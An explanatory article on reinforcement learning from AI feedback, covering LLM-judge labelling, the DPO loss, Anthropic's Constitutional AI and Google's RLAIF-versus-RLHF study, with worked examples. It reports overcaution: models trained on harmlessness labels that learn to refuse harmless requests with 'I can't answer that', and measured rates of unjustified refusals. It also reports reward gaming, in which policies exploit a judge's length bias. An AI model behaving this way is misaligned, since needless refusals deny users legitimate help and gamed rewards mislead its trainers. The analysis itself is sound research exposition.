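# AI feedback as training data: preference pairs from a model's own answers, labelled by a language-model judge

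## How a model's own answers become preference pairs, and what could make the labels wrong

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model on comparisons between answers, with a language model making the comparisons. It grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind ChatGPT and most chat assistants since. In RLHF, human annotators read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and training then shifts the model towards the kind of answer they marked. In RLAIF, a second model, or the same model in a second role, marks the better answer, and the rest of the training process can stay the same.

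Anthropic introduced the term RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) in 2022 with Constitutional AI, its method for training a chat model to be harmless. RLAIF has since become a default in the field, largely because AI labels are much cheaper than human ones. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) estimates that a single human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while a label from a strong model costs less than a cent. But training on a judge's verdicts about helpfulness relies on those verdicts tracking helpfulness, and no step of the training checks that they do.

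### From prompt to verdict

The model being trained is called the policy. It writes an answer by randomly drawing one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time according to the tokens' probabilities, so one prompt can yield many different answers. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

A team starts by collecting prompts, often from the data used to teach the policy to follow instructions, and samples several answers to each. Answers that come from the policy itself are called on-policy data. The number of answers per prompt depends on the team's budget and taste. For rejection sampling, a related method that trains only on the best answers, Lambert reports that successful implementations use ten to thirty or more per prompt.

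A language-model judge then compares the two answers. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) built the judge's prompt from a preamble explaining the task, optional worked examples, the text with its two candidate answers, and a closing line such as "Preferred Response=". They took the probabilities the judge gave to "1" and "2" as the next token and rescaled them to sum to one. In a variant, they had the judge write out its reasoning before they took the probabilities.

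Judges tend to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, so Lee and colleagues ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. For example, if the judge gives answer A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, the average is 0.7. If a judge responded only to position and always gave 0.9 to the first answer, A would get 0.9 in one order and 0.1 in the other. The average would be 0.5, which correctly indicates no preference between the answers.

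Another option is to discard the doubtful pairs. In *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model*, Tu, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked a small GPT-4o model to compare movements of a simulated robot arm in both orders, and discarded every pair for which the two orders gave different winners. The labels' agreement with the task's built-in reward rose from 58.2% to 64.8%. Keeping those pairs as ties worked less well. Chat answers are very different from robot movements, but the method carries over because an experimenter can swap the positions of two answers without changing the answers themselves, which isn't possible with their length or tone.

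### Choosing between two answers, or scoring each alone

A pairwise judge sees two answers and picks one. A judge can also score a single answer on a scale. Lee and colleagues did this too, with scores from 1 to 10, and again used the judge's probabilities, this time to calculate a weighted average. If the judge puts 20% on a 6, 50% on a 7 and 30% on an 8, the answer's score is 7.1. Scoring each answer separately takes one call to the judge per answer, and a team can build pairs from the scores afterwards.

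Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found that pairwise comparison and separate scoring can give different verdicts when an answer has an appealing but irrelevant feature. They took pairs of chatbot answers, recorded which one the judge favoured, and had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, more long-winded or more flattering. Across four open-weight judges, the verdict flipped in favour of the rewritten answer about 35% of the time with pairwise comparison and about 9% of the time with separate scores. In a second test, the judge had to assess only whether the answers followed the prompt's formatting instructions. Both answers followed all of them, so the correct verdict was a tie. Separate scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases. The pairwise judges called a tie in only 2% to 7%, although they had an explicit option to do so and were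 instructed to be objective and disregard length.

This is a strong case for scoring when the answers are equally good. But a judge that sees only one answer at a time can miss a small difference that a comparison would reveal, as Tripathi and colleagues acknowledge. Two answers with the same score also can't form a training pair.

A judge's verdict can be stored as a hard label, which records only the winner, or as a soft label, which keeps the probability, say 0.7 against 0.3. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists three ways to get a soft label from a judge: ask repeatedly and average the votes, ask for a number directly, or read the token probabilities, as Lee and colleagues did. Hard labels give a verdict close to a coin toss as much weight as a confident one. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) changes the training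 loss so that it shrinks towards zero as the two answers approach a tie, with clear gains where most labels were only modestly confident. Soft labels are useful for that reason, but the probability comes from the judge, so a judge that is confidently wrong about long answers will produce soft labels that give a high probability to the wrong answer.

### The formulas that turn verdicts into training

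Nearly all of these methods rest on a model of comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that answer a beats answer b:

P(a beats b | x) = exp(r(x, a)) / (exp(r(x, a)) + exp(r(x, b))) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

Here x is the prompt, and r(x, a) is the reward, a single number for how good a is as an answer to x. The reward is an assumption of the model and is never observed. The function exp is the exponential, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. Adding the same amount to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged, so pairwise data can identify only differences in reward, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. A chosen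 answer may therefore still be bad if the rejected one was worse.

Classic RLHF uses the formula to fit a reward model, a network that gives any answer a score, and then runs reinforcement learning to raise the policy's score, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from a known result. For a given reward and a drift penalty of strength β, the best possible policy is

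π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where y is an answer, π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives it, and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x). Z is hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible answer. But it depends on the prompt alone, so when one subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, it cancels. Everything left over is a probability that the two models can compute directly. Substituting it into the Bradley–Terry formula, and taking the negative logarithm of the probability of the verdict, yields the DPO loss for one pair:

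L = −log σ( β log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)) )

The chosen answer is y⁺ and the rejected one is y⁻. The policy under training is π, and π₀ is a frozen copy of it from before training. All logarithms are natural. Training adjusts the policy's weights to lower the average of L over all pairs.

### One prompt, four answers

Take the prompt "Why did my bread come out dense?" and four answers from the policy, which a judge scores on the ten-point scale.

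| Answer | Judge's score | Role in the pair |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7.1 | not used |
| B | 4.6 | rejected |
| C | 8.2 | chosen |
| D | 5.9 | not used |

C has the highest score and becomes the chosen answer. Rules for picking the rejected answer differ. UltraFeedback, an early and widely used set of AI labels, pairs the winner with a randomly picked lower-scoring answer. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) reports that a conventional way of building pairs stops working well as the number of samples grows, and recommends a rejected answer about two standard deviations below the prompt's mean score. Here the mean is 6.45 and the standard deviation is 1.34, so the target is about 3.8, and B's score is the closest.

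Before the first update, the policy and its frozen copy are identical, so both ratios in the loss equal 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log σ(0) = −log 0.5 = 0.693. Suppose the log-probability is −62 for C and −58 for B (whole answers are always very improbable), and an update moves C up to −60 and B down to −61. The log-ratios are then +2 and −3. With β at 0.1, the quantity inside σ is 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−3) = 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is 0.622, the loss drops to 0.474.

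An update that took C to −63 and B to −64 would also give 0.5 and the same loss, even though it would make the policy less likely to produce the answer the judge preferred. Lambert describes DPO runs in which this happens, with both probabilities falling and the rejected answer's falling further. Some researchers suspect that the lost probability goes to answers that nobody has judged.

DPO also weights each pair's effect on the policy, in proportion to σ(rejected answer's implied reward − chosen answer's implied reward). This value is 0.5 at the start of the example and 0.38 after the first update, so a pair has less effect as the policy learns to rank its answers the way the label does. The drawback is that a mislabelled pair has more effect the better the policy has learned the correct ranking.

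The scores, 8.2 and 4.6, only determine which answer is treated as preferred and which as rejected. The calculation doesn't use their values. If the judge had scored B highest because B was the longest, the calculation would have been the same, with the two answers swapped.

### What people still supply

This procedure does without human-written text only in the narrow sense that no person writes or ranks an answer. People still write many of the prompts, or the seed examples from which a model generates more. They also write the judge's instructions, a text rubric that Rafailov and colleagues describe as the only human supervision in the labelling. Lee and colleagues also hand-picked the worked examples they showed their judge.

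The largest human contribution to AI feedback is in the judge's own training, which also makes it the hardest to see. The judge's standards for a good answer come from text that people wrote and, for a judge such as GPT-4, from an earlier round of RLHF in which people compared answers. AI feedback is therefore partly indirect human feedback, and it can pass on the annotators' mistakes along with their judgment. Lambert lists preferences for verbosity and for agreement with the user among the biases that preference data passes on in this way.

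### What the judge is supposed to measure

Social scientists use the word "construct" for a quality that can't be observed directly, such as anxiety or intelligence, and distinguish it from the questionnaire or test that stands in for it. Helpfulness and harmlessness are constructs. Roughly, helpfulness is how far an answer serves the person who asked, and harmlessness is how far it avoids contributing to injury. In the human comparisons that Lee and colleagues used, annotators had to choose the more "informative and honest" answer for helpfulness and the safer one for harmlessness. These criteria are reasonable stand-ins, but an informative answer can still be useless to the person who asked.

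A few lines of code can check a sum, or whether every sentence begins with the letter g, but helpfulness and harmlessness have no answer key. Lambert illustrates the difference by printing two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish and asking which is better. The main difficulty in judging helpfulness is not knowing the reader. An explanation of gluten development that suits a professional baker may lose someone on their second loaf. Harmlessness is hard to judge without knowing the consequences, since the same paragraph on drug doses can be routine for a nurse and dangerous for somebody else. Answers are also hard to rank by harmlessness. Lee and colleagues found so many equally safe that they had their human evaluators mark each answer harmless or harmful by itself.

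Without an answer key, a judge can still be assessed for reliability and validity. Reliability is how far it gives the same verdict when nothing relevant has changed, for instance when it is run again or the order of the answers is swapped. Validity is how far its verdicts reflect the quality it is meant to judge, rather than something that tends to accompany that quality. A teacher who marks essays by their handwriting may give the same essay the same mark every time, and may even agree fairly well with colleagues because careful students often write neatly, but the marks still measure handwriting. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that language-model judges can also be reliable without being valid, and build formal tests on this point.

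A judge can answer its question correctly and still produce wrong labels if the question doesn't measure what the researchers intended. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study that meant to measure false assertions by AI agents working as a team. The judge was asked whether a statement was incompatible with the facts, so an agent that reported a teammate's error was marked as hallucinating. Three capable judges reproduced the mistake when the researchers scored them in the original way, and a more accurate judge would not have fixed it because the question itself was wrong.

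### Errors that average out and errors that add up

How much a wrong label matters depends on what kind of wrong it is. Take the harmless kind first. Suppose that well-informed people would prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and that something flips a share e of the labels at random. A label in favour of A can arise in two ways, from a preference for A that nothing flipped, with probability (1 − e)p, or from a preference for B that got flipped, with probability e(1 − p). The rate that shows up in the data is the sum:

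observed rate = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p)

Subtracting one half from this gives (1 − 2e)(p − ½). Random flips therefore multiply the distance from an even split by 1 − 2e, which shrinks it but doesn't change its sign as long as e is below one half. If p is 0.8, A's share in the data falls to 0.68 with a fifth of labels flipped and 0.56 with two fifths flipped, so A is still preferred. The order reverses only when e is above one half. At e = 0.6, A's share is 0.44.

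Flipped labels do increase the amount of data needed. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) uses the same noise model and corrects the DPO loss for a known flip rate e. Its bound on the remaining error grows with 1/(1 − 2e) and falls with the square root of the number of pairs. Compared with having no flips, keeping the same guarantee would take about 2.8 times as many pairs at e = 0.2 and 25 times as many at e = 0.4.

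Experiments with deliberately spoiled labels are consistent with this. In one setting of *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), a model trained with ordinary DPO beat the starting model in 85.4% of comparisons when no labels were flipped, 80.4% when a fifth were flipped, and 69.8% when two fifths were flipped. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced labels with arbitrary ones and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a standard test set. Accuracy was 0.804 with a quarter of the labels arbitrary, 0.757 with half, and 0.722 with three quarters. It fell to near chance (0.532) only when every label was arbitrary.

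Suppose two judges each label 1,000 pairs. One makes random errors, and the other tends to favour longer answers. The longer answer is better in 500 of the pairs, and the shorter answer is better in the other 500.

| | Random slips | Leaning to length |
|---|---|---|
| Right when the longer answer is better (of 500) | 400 | 475 |
| Right when the shorter answer is better (of 500) | 400 | 325 |
| Right overall (of 1,000) | 800 | 800 |
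| Labels that favour the longer answer | 500 | 650 |

Both judges are right 80% of the time, so they look equally good if we measure only their agreement with a trusted set of labels. But their labels produce different reward models. Suppose we fit a Bradley–Terry reward model to each set of labels, with one term for being the better answer and one for being the longer. The weights are 1.39 for better and 0 for longer with the first judge's labels, and 1.78 and 1.16 with the second's. When two answers are equally good, the second reward model gives the longer one a 0.76 probability of being preferred.

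The length bias does more harm once a policy trains against such a reward, because adding words is easier than improving an answer. If each extra stretch of text earned the same bonus (a simplification), two of them would add 2.33 to the reward, more than being the better answer adds. Collecting more labels from the same judge doesn't help, because ten thousand pairs would contain about 6,500 labels for the longer answer, and the estimate would only become more precise around the wrong value. The correction for random flips doesn't remove the bias either. It assumes one flip rate for all pairs, but this judge errs on 5% of pairs where the better answer is longer and 35% of pairs where it is shorter.

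*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes the same argument about human annotators whose condition, such as tiredness, could bias their choices in one direction. Networks often tolerate a good deal of random mislabelling, but a reward model is likely to learn an error that always points the same way, and more data does not reliably prevent this.

Real label errors seldom fit neatly into either column of the table. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that about 6% of the labels in UltraFeedback are wrong, and argues that errors in preference data are generally concentrated on complex or ambiguous prompts. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are noisy but have little bias, while AI preference data are less noisy but more biased. This is more a practitioner's impression than a measurement, and human annotators also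 tend to favour long answers. If it is even roughly right, though, a team that switches from human to AI labels will have fewer random errors, which average out with more data, but more systematic errors, which don't.

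## Constitutional AI: the model labels its own answers for harmlessness

Anthropic's first attempt at a harmless assistant relied on human labels, which had a systematic error. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to bait a chatbot into harmful replies and, at each turn, mark the more harmful of two. The researchers let the workers decide what "harmful" meant. A model trained on such data can score very well by learning to spot suspicious requests and reply "I can't answer that". Some of the early models also recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

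In a later outside audit of these labels, *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read about 4,200 replies that had been chosen as the less harmful of their pair. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the model declined for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request. In another 44.5%, the model failed, for example by repeating the question or printing a string of symbols. The remaining 43.7% were harmful but had been chosen because the alternative was worse.

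Eight months after the first paper, much the same team published an alternative, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). They kept human labels for helpfulness but had a language model label harmlessness by following a short list of written principles, which they called a constitution. They wanted an assistant that turns down a bad request and explains why, and they wanted to be able to change the goal of training by editing the list, without collecting tens of thousands of new labels. According to *Living constitutions* (2026), Anthropic has used the method, with a changing constitution, for every Claude model.

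### Critique, revision and fine-tuning

Bai and colleagues started with an assistant trained only to be helpful, which would assist with almost anything. They gave it 182,831 prompts designed to draw out bad behaviour, of which people had written 42,496 and a model had generated the rest. In one example, a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommended an app called VeryEasyHack. The researchers then told the model to identify what was harmful, unethical or illegal in its reply, and it wrote that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy. When told to rewrite the reply, it advised against hacking and mentioned the legal risk. The researchers ran this cycle four times for each prompt, each time drawing the instructions at random from a list of 16.

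Many of the critiques were inaccurate or overstated, but the first revision nearly always removed most of the harm. Large models revised about as well without a critique, but the researchers kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful. Crowdworkers found the fine-tuned model less harmful than the helpful-only assistant, but more harmful than a model trained with human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

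### Two answers, one principle, one question

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model became the policy. It wrote two answers to each of the same 182,831 prompts, and a judge chose between them. The judge was usually a plain pretrained model with no chat training, so the policy labelled its own answers only in a loose sense.

The judge's prompt contained, in order, a few worked examples, the conversation, one principle drawn at random from a second list of 16, the two answers marked (A) and (B), and the words "The answer is:". Under one of the principles, the judge had to decide which answer was less harmful by picking the one that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. Bai and colleagues rescaled the probabilities of (A) and (B) to sum to one, as Lee and colleagues later did. If the judge gave (A) a probability of 0.45 and (B) 0.15, with the rest on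 other continuations, the label would be 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B.

Anthropic combined these labels with 135,296 helpfulness comparisons by crowdworkers and trained a single preference model (its name for a reward model) on the whole set. The experiment, which predates DPO, then used reinforcement learning to train the policy to produce answers that the preference model scored higher. The reinforcement learning used about 1.28 million prompts, roughly 14% of them written by people.

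The language model labelled only the harmlessness comparisons, though the method is known for doing without human feedback. Humans labelled about 43% of the comparisons used to train the final model, including all of those for helpfulness. Bai and colleagues expected that a model could also learn helpfulness without human labels, but left that to later work. The experiment is therefore evidence about a language-model judge of harmlessness, used alongside many human labels that kept the policy helpful. Without those labels, training would have done little to discourage the policy from refusing everything.

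The division between helpfulness and harmlessness wasn't complete either. Three of the 16 judging principles mention helpfulness, and under two of those the judge picks the answer that is most helpful, honest and harmless.

### How well the judge did

Anthropic researchers had earlier written 221 conversations, each ending in two possible replies, and ranked the replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. By late 2022 the best models agreed with the researchers' ranking on well over 90% of these comparisons. Bai and colleagues therefore wrote 217 harder ones, mostly about subtle harms, including some in which the worse reply was evasive and the better one was harmless and useful.

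On the combined 438 comparisons, large judges did significantly better when they wrote out their reasoning first, and slightly better still when the researchers averaged over five samples of reasoning. The largest judge, with 52 billion parameters, scored slightly below a preference model trained on several hundred thousand human labels, though the trend suggested that larger judges would match it.

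The judge's accuracy of above 90% measures its agreement with the people who wrote the test, and other people agree with them less. Bai and colleagues' earlier paper cites a mean human score of 75% on the older comparisons, and reports that Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of a sample of ordinary pairs. The judge had evidently learned something close to the researchers' standard, which is what they wanted. The test comparisons were also written to have a right answer. Two samples from the same policy are often much more alike, so the judge was probably less accurate on the pairs it labelled for training.

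Bai and colleagues also checked whether the judge was well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the verdicts a well-calibrated judge gives with a probability of 0.8 are correct. The judge was reasonably well calibrated on the new test questions. That would explain why soft labels, which keep the probabilities, led to much better results than hard labels when the judge answered without written reasoning.

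The most direct evidence about the finished models came from crowdworkers, who held conversations in which two models each offered a reply at every turn, and picked the better one. The researchers collected 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness across 24 saved versions of their models. They converted the wins into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess, where a model with a lead of d points wins a share 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of comparisons. A lead of 100 points corresponds to 64%. This is the Bradley–Terry model in different units, with one unit of reward worth about 174 Elo points.

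The models trained on AI labels were significantly more harmless than those trained on human labels, and more harmless than the policy before reinforcement learning. They were also less harmful at any given level of helpfulness. Having the judge reason in writing made the policy slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

### Mixing principles

Bai and colleagues made several fixes to the labels, and two of them help show what the judge was producing. The first was to draw a principle at random for each pair. When the judge used the same principle for every pair, the preference model was notably less robust, though they report this only as a qualitative observation.

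A likely reason is that each principle's wording biases the labels in its own way. Under one principle, the judge picks the more age-appropriate and family-friendly answer, and under another, the one that sounds more like Martin Luther King Jr. or Mahatma Gandhi. If the judge had used the family-friendly principle for the whole dataset, the preference model would have learned to give low scores to any frank discussion of sex or drugs, including good advice. With 16 principles, the judge applies each one to only about 11,400 pairs, and the preference model mostly learns what the principles have in common. Mixing them turns some of the judge's bias into noise, which harms the preference model less.

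It can't correct a leaning that many of the principles share. Five of the 16 call for an answer that is polite, friendly, respectful, cordial or pleasant. Courtesy is a good quality in an assistant, but a courteous answer can still contain dangerous instructions.

### Clamping the probabilities

The second repair was to clamp the probabilities from the judge that reasoned in writing. Its reasoning usually ended by naming the better answer, so the probabilities it then gave (A) and (B) were close to 0 or 1, and policies trained on these labels gave more extreme responses. Clamping replaces any probability outside a fixed range with the nearest value inside it. A range of 20% to 80% helped slightly, and a range of 40% to 60% helped more. Bai and colleagues used the narrower range for their main results.

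The arithmetic shows how drastic this is. Let t be the label for answer A, and let p be the preference model's Bradley–Terry probability that A wins. The usual loss for a soft label is

L = −t log p − (1 − t) log(1 − p)

This is lowest when p = t, so each pair pulls the gap between the two rewards towards log(t / (1 − t)). For a verdict of 0.99 the clamp makes a large difference:

| Range allowed | Label | Reward gap that fits the label |
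|---|---|---|
| No clamp | 0.99 | 4.60 |
| 20% to 80% | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 40% to 60% | 0.60 | 0.41 |

The clamp limited how strongly any one verdict could influence the preference model, but it also understated the judge's accuracy. A label of 0.6 would be accurate if the judge were right six times out of ten, and on the test questions it did far better than that. The clamp also discarded information. Nearly every verdict started out near 0 or 1, so nearly every clamped label was either 0.4 or 0.6, and an obvious case counted the same as a close one.

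Written reasoning made the verdicts more accurate on the test but made their probabilities useless as a measure of the judge's uncertainty. A team that chose its judge by test accuracy alone would have picked the reasoning judge and, without clamping the probabilities, trained a worse policy.

### Harsh answers and stock comfort

Even with these repairs, training the policy for too long made some of its answers to hostile prompts too harsh. Other answers contained the same comforting phrases whatever the user had asked. For example, when asked whether terrorist attacks can be justified, the policy generated a long condemnation of terrorism followed by "You are valid, valued, and cared for."

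This answer doesn't seem to clearly break any of the 16 principles. It is friendly and unbiased, and it doesn't encourage anything illegal. The shared preference for courtesy may have contributed to the answer, although Bai and colleagues don't trace the phrase to any particular principle. Human labels can lead to the same problem, since the earlier models that kept recommending therapy were trained on them.

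One remedy was to edit the constitution. Three of the final principles tell the judge to avoid answers that sound preachy, accusatory, condescending or the like, and the researchers thought this improved the policy's behaviour. This is an advantage of the method, because fixing the same fault in human labels would have required new instructions and new data. The edits also introduced human judgment that the label counts don't capture. Bai and colleagues chose the principles in what they describe as a fairly ad hoc and iterative way, revising them when they disliked the policy's answers.

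### A different definition of harmless

The crowdworkers who compared the finished models were told to prefer thoughtful, transparent answers to evasive ones when both were similarly harmless. Earlier crowdworkers did not have this instruction. The models trained on human harmlessness labels had learned from the older data, which rewarded evasiveness. Bai and colleagues suspect that the new instruction lowered these models' scores and raised those of the helpful-only models, and they report a much smaller gap between the two than in their earlier paper.

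An instruction like this can matter a lot. Suppose one model flatly refuses 100 hostile prompts, while another responds to 90 of them with a harmless explanation of its objections and to the other 10 with something harmful. Workers who look only at harm will choose each model equally often in the 90 pairs where both responses are harmless.

| | Prefer the less harmful answer | Same, but prefer the less evasive one in a tie |
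|---|---|---|
| Wins for the model that refuses | 55 | 10 |
| Wins for the model that explains | 45 | 90 |
| Elo lead of the model that explains | −35 | +382 |

The second model goes from narrowly losing on "harmlessness" to winning nine times out of ten, even though neither model has changed and it is the only one of the two that ever does harm.

Something similar happened in the experiment itself, where the harmlessness Elo score of the model trained on human labels of both qualities fell late in training. Bai and colleagues also used a second measure. In an earlier project, crowdworkers had tried to get a model to say something harmful and rated their success from 0 to 4. The researchers trained a language model to predict these ratings and applied it to 256 answers to each of 64 hand-picked prompts. On this measure, the model trained on human labels became steadily less harmful during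 training, as did the models trained on AI labels. The researchers warn that the scores aren't precise, because workers may have used the scale differently. But the model became more harmful on one measure and less harmful on the other, and the most natural explanation is that it was refusing more and more, which only the Elo score penalised.

Anthropic gave crowdworkers a similar instruction in a follow-up, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), which tested constitutions about what is good for humanity. Workers were told to mark down evasive answers when both answers were harmless, so the harmlessness score partly measured helpfulness, and a model that had become less helpful also scored worse on harmlessness.

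The new definition is arguably better. In one published sample, a user asks what the best career path is for a woman, and the older model says it is unable to respond, which makes nobody safer. Bai and colleagues had already proposed in an earlier paper that the ideal response to a dangerous request would explain the harm and perhaps talk the user out of it, as a hostage negotiator might. But because the definition changed along with the source of the labels, we can't tell from the Elo results how much of the improvement came from using an AI judge. Human labellers given the new instruction might have produced a similar model. The starting points also differed, since reinforcement learning on AI labels began from the model fine-tuned on revisions, while reinforcement learning on human labels began from a plain pretrained model. Isolating the judge's effect requires giving people and the model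 the same question about the same kind of answers, as Google did the following year when it compared AI labels with human labels.

Written principles don't fully settle what the labels mean, because the judge still has to interpret both the principle and the request. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, point out that a label based on a misread request can push a model towards unsafe answers or needless refusals, and that a judge's verdict leaves no record of the misreading. In their system, a language model only fills in facts, such as whether a request asks for actionable steps and whether the answer is a refusal. Fixed rules then sort the answers into five grades, from best to worst: helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and harmful compliance.

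That ranking is a definition of harmlessness that anyone can read and dispute, and it places needless refusals near the bottom. DPO on 465 pairs had a modest effect on a policy. Refusals of harmless prompts that looked unsafe fell from 45.2% to 40.8%, and refusals of toxic prompts fell from 86.1% to 85.0%. The records let people retrace a label, but somebody still has to check whether the model got the facts right.

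### Replications on open models

Researchers outside Anthropic have repeated parts of the method on much smaller models, with mixed results. Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024) used Mistral 7B and paired each revised answer (chosen) with the original (rejected), so no judge compared two samples. The trained model avoided undesirable content on 10 of 10 hostile prompts, and a baseline did so on 5. When a well-known jailbreak was added to the prompts, the trained model avoided it on 5 and the baseline on 1. The trained model was not clearly less helpful.

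The test used only ten prompts, but the model fine-tuned only on the revisions got exactly the same results as the one that went on to preference training, so the whole improvement in this test seems to have come from the first stage. *Multilingual Constitutional AI* reports 50% more harmless outputs from constitutional preference training on a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model.

Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, came closer to the original second stage, with Llama 3 8B as the policy. GPT-4o, a far stronger model, chose the better answer in each pair of Llama's answers according to Anthropic's principles, and Zhang used about 5,000 of these pairs to train Llama with DPO. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%. The average score on MT-Bench, a test of chat quality, fell from 6.05 to 5.46, mostly because answers to follow-up questions got worse.

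Some outputs also degenerated into endless sign-offs wishing the user a great day. Zhang found that the small model had learned to repeat itself from the first stage's revised answers, many of which contained repeated emojis, so better labels from the judge would not have fixed the problem. The sign-offs resemble the stock comforting replies of Anthropic's overtrained models, but the cause is different.

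How well self-critique works depends heavily on the model. In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, Chacón Menke and Tan (2025) tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They disabled the models' tendency to refuse, then had them critique and revise their answers to 90 harmful prompts, without any training. The two models based on Llama removed much of the harm. Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 often failed to identify it, and some critiques suggested ways to improve the harmful answer.

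Qwen2.5 was better at recognising harm when the question was multiple-choice. When the researchers asked it whether a described action was wrong, it nearly always answered no, and its accuracy was 54%, close to guessing. On multiple-choice safety questions it scored between 68% and 88%, depending on the topic. That is mildly encouraging for Anthropic's second stage, which poses a multiple-choice question, but it also means that a judge's verdict on harm can depend on the form of the question.

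The phrasing of the principles may also affect what a policy learns. Kyrychenko, Zhou and Bogucka (2025) found that models fine-tuned with Constitutional AI did well on negatively framed principles, which describe what to avoid, and struggled with positively framed ones. Harmlessness may therefore have been easier than helpfulness to hand over to a model for labelling, because it is largely a matter of avoiding things, while helpfulness is much harder to write as a list of things not to do.

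## Google's comparison of AI labels with human labels

Anthropic's results with Constitutional AI couldn't isolate the effect of the judge. Lee and colleagues at Google ran a more controlled test. They had a language model label pairs of answers that people had already labelled, then trained one policy on each set of labels. Human evaluators compared the policies. The study first appeared in 2023 and in final form in 2024, so its models are long out of date, but few later studies have separated the two kinds of label as cleanly.

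The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, writing helpful dialogue replies, and writing harmless ones. The summaries came from a set of about 92,000 pairs that OpenAI had collected. For dialogue, the team used Anthropic's crowdworker comparisons, with more than 40,000 pairs for helpfulness and a similar number for harmlessness.

The judge was PaLM 2 Large, a Google model from 2023, and the policy was the much smaller PaLM 2 Extra-Small. For summaries, the researchers first fine-tuned the policy on human-written summaries of Reddit posts. For dialogue, they started from a version that already followed instructions. These starting models were also the baselines. The researchers then trained a reward model on each set of labels and used reinforcement learning to raise the policy's score from that reward model.

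### How far the judge agreed with people

Lee and colleagues showed the judge each pair of answers in both orders and averaged its soft labels. The harmlessness prompt asked the judge to pick the more harmful answer, so they treated the other answer as the preferred one.

The averaging was necessary, especially for small judges. The researchers counted how often a judge picked the same position in both orders, which means it chose a different answer when the two were swapped.

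| Judge | Same position picked in both orders | Position it then favoured | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Large | 18% | first (94% of cases) | 78.0% |
| PaLM 2 Small | 21% | second (91%) | 73.8% |
| PaLM 2 Extra-Small | 56% | second (99%) | 62.7% |

Averaging turns most of these errors into labels close to a tie, which have little influence on the reward model. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses GPT-4.1 nano to evaluate summaries and applies a stricter rule, counting a pair as a tie whenever the two orders give different winners.

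Agreement with people is the share of pairs on which the judge and the human annotator chose the same answer:

agreement = (1/D) × Σ 1[judge's more probable answer = annotator's choice]

D is the number of pairs, and the bracket is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If the judge gives the annotator's choice probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.55 and 0.45 on four pairs, agreement is 75%. The narrow miss at 0.45 lowers agreement as much as a confident mistake would, so the metric leaves out the judge's confidence, which soft labels are meant to keep.

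With the best prompt for each task, agreement reached 78.0% for summaries, 69.1% for helpfulness and 72.1% for harmlessness. Asking the judge to reason in writing usually helped a little. Worked examples helped only for harmlessness, and including eight lowered agreement on summaries from 77.4% to 69.8%. Averaging over several samples of reasoning made Google's judge worse, although it had slightly improved Anthropic's. With 16 samples at the most random setting, agreement fell from 78.0% to 72.8%.

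The judge's 78.0% agreement with people is close to the 73% to 77% that earlier research had found between human annotators on the summary data. However, Lee and colleagues measured it only on summary pairs where the annotator had expressed a strong preference, and those are presumably the easy ones. The judge also labelled the close pairs for training, and it probably agreed with people less often on those.

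### What the evaluators preferred

The evaluators saw answers from several policies and ranked them without ties, except on harmlessness, where they judged each answer separately. Three people rated each of the roughly 2,000 sets of answers.

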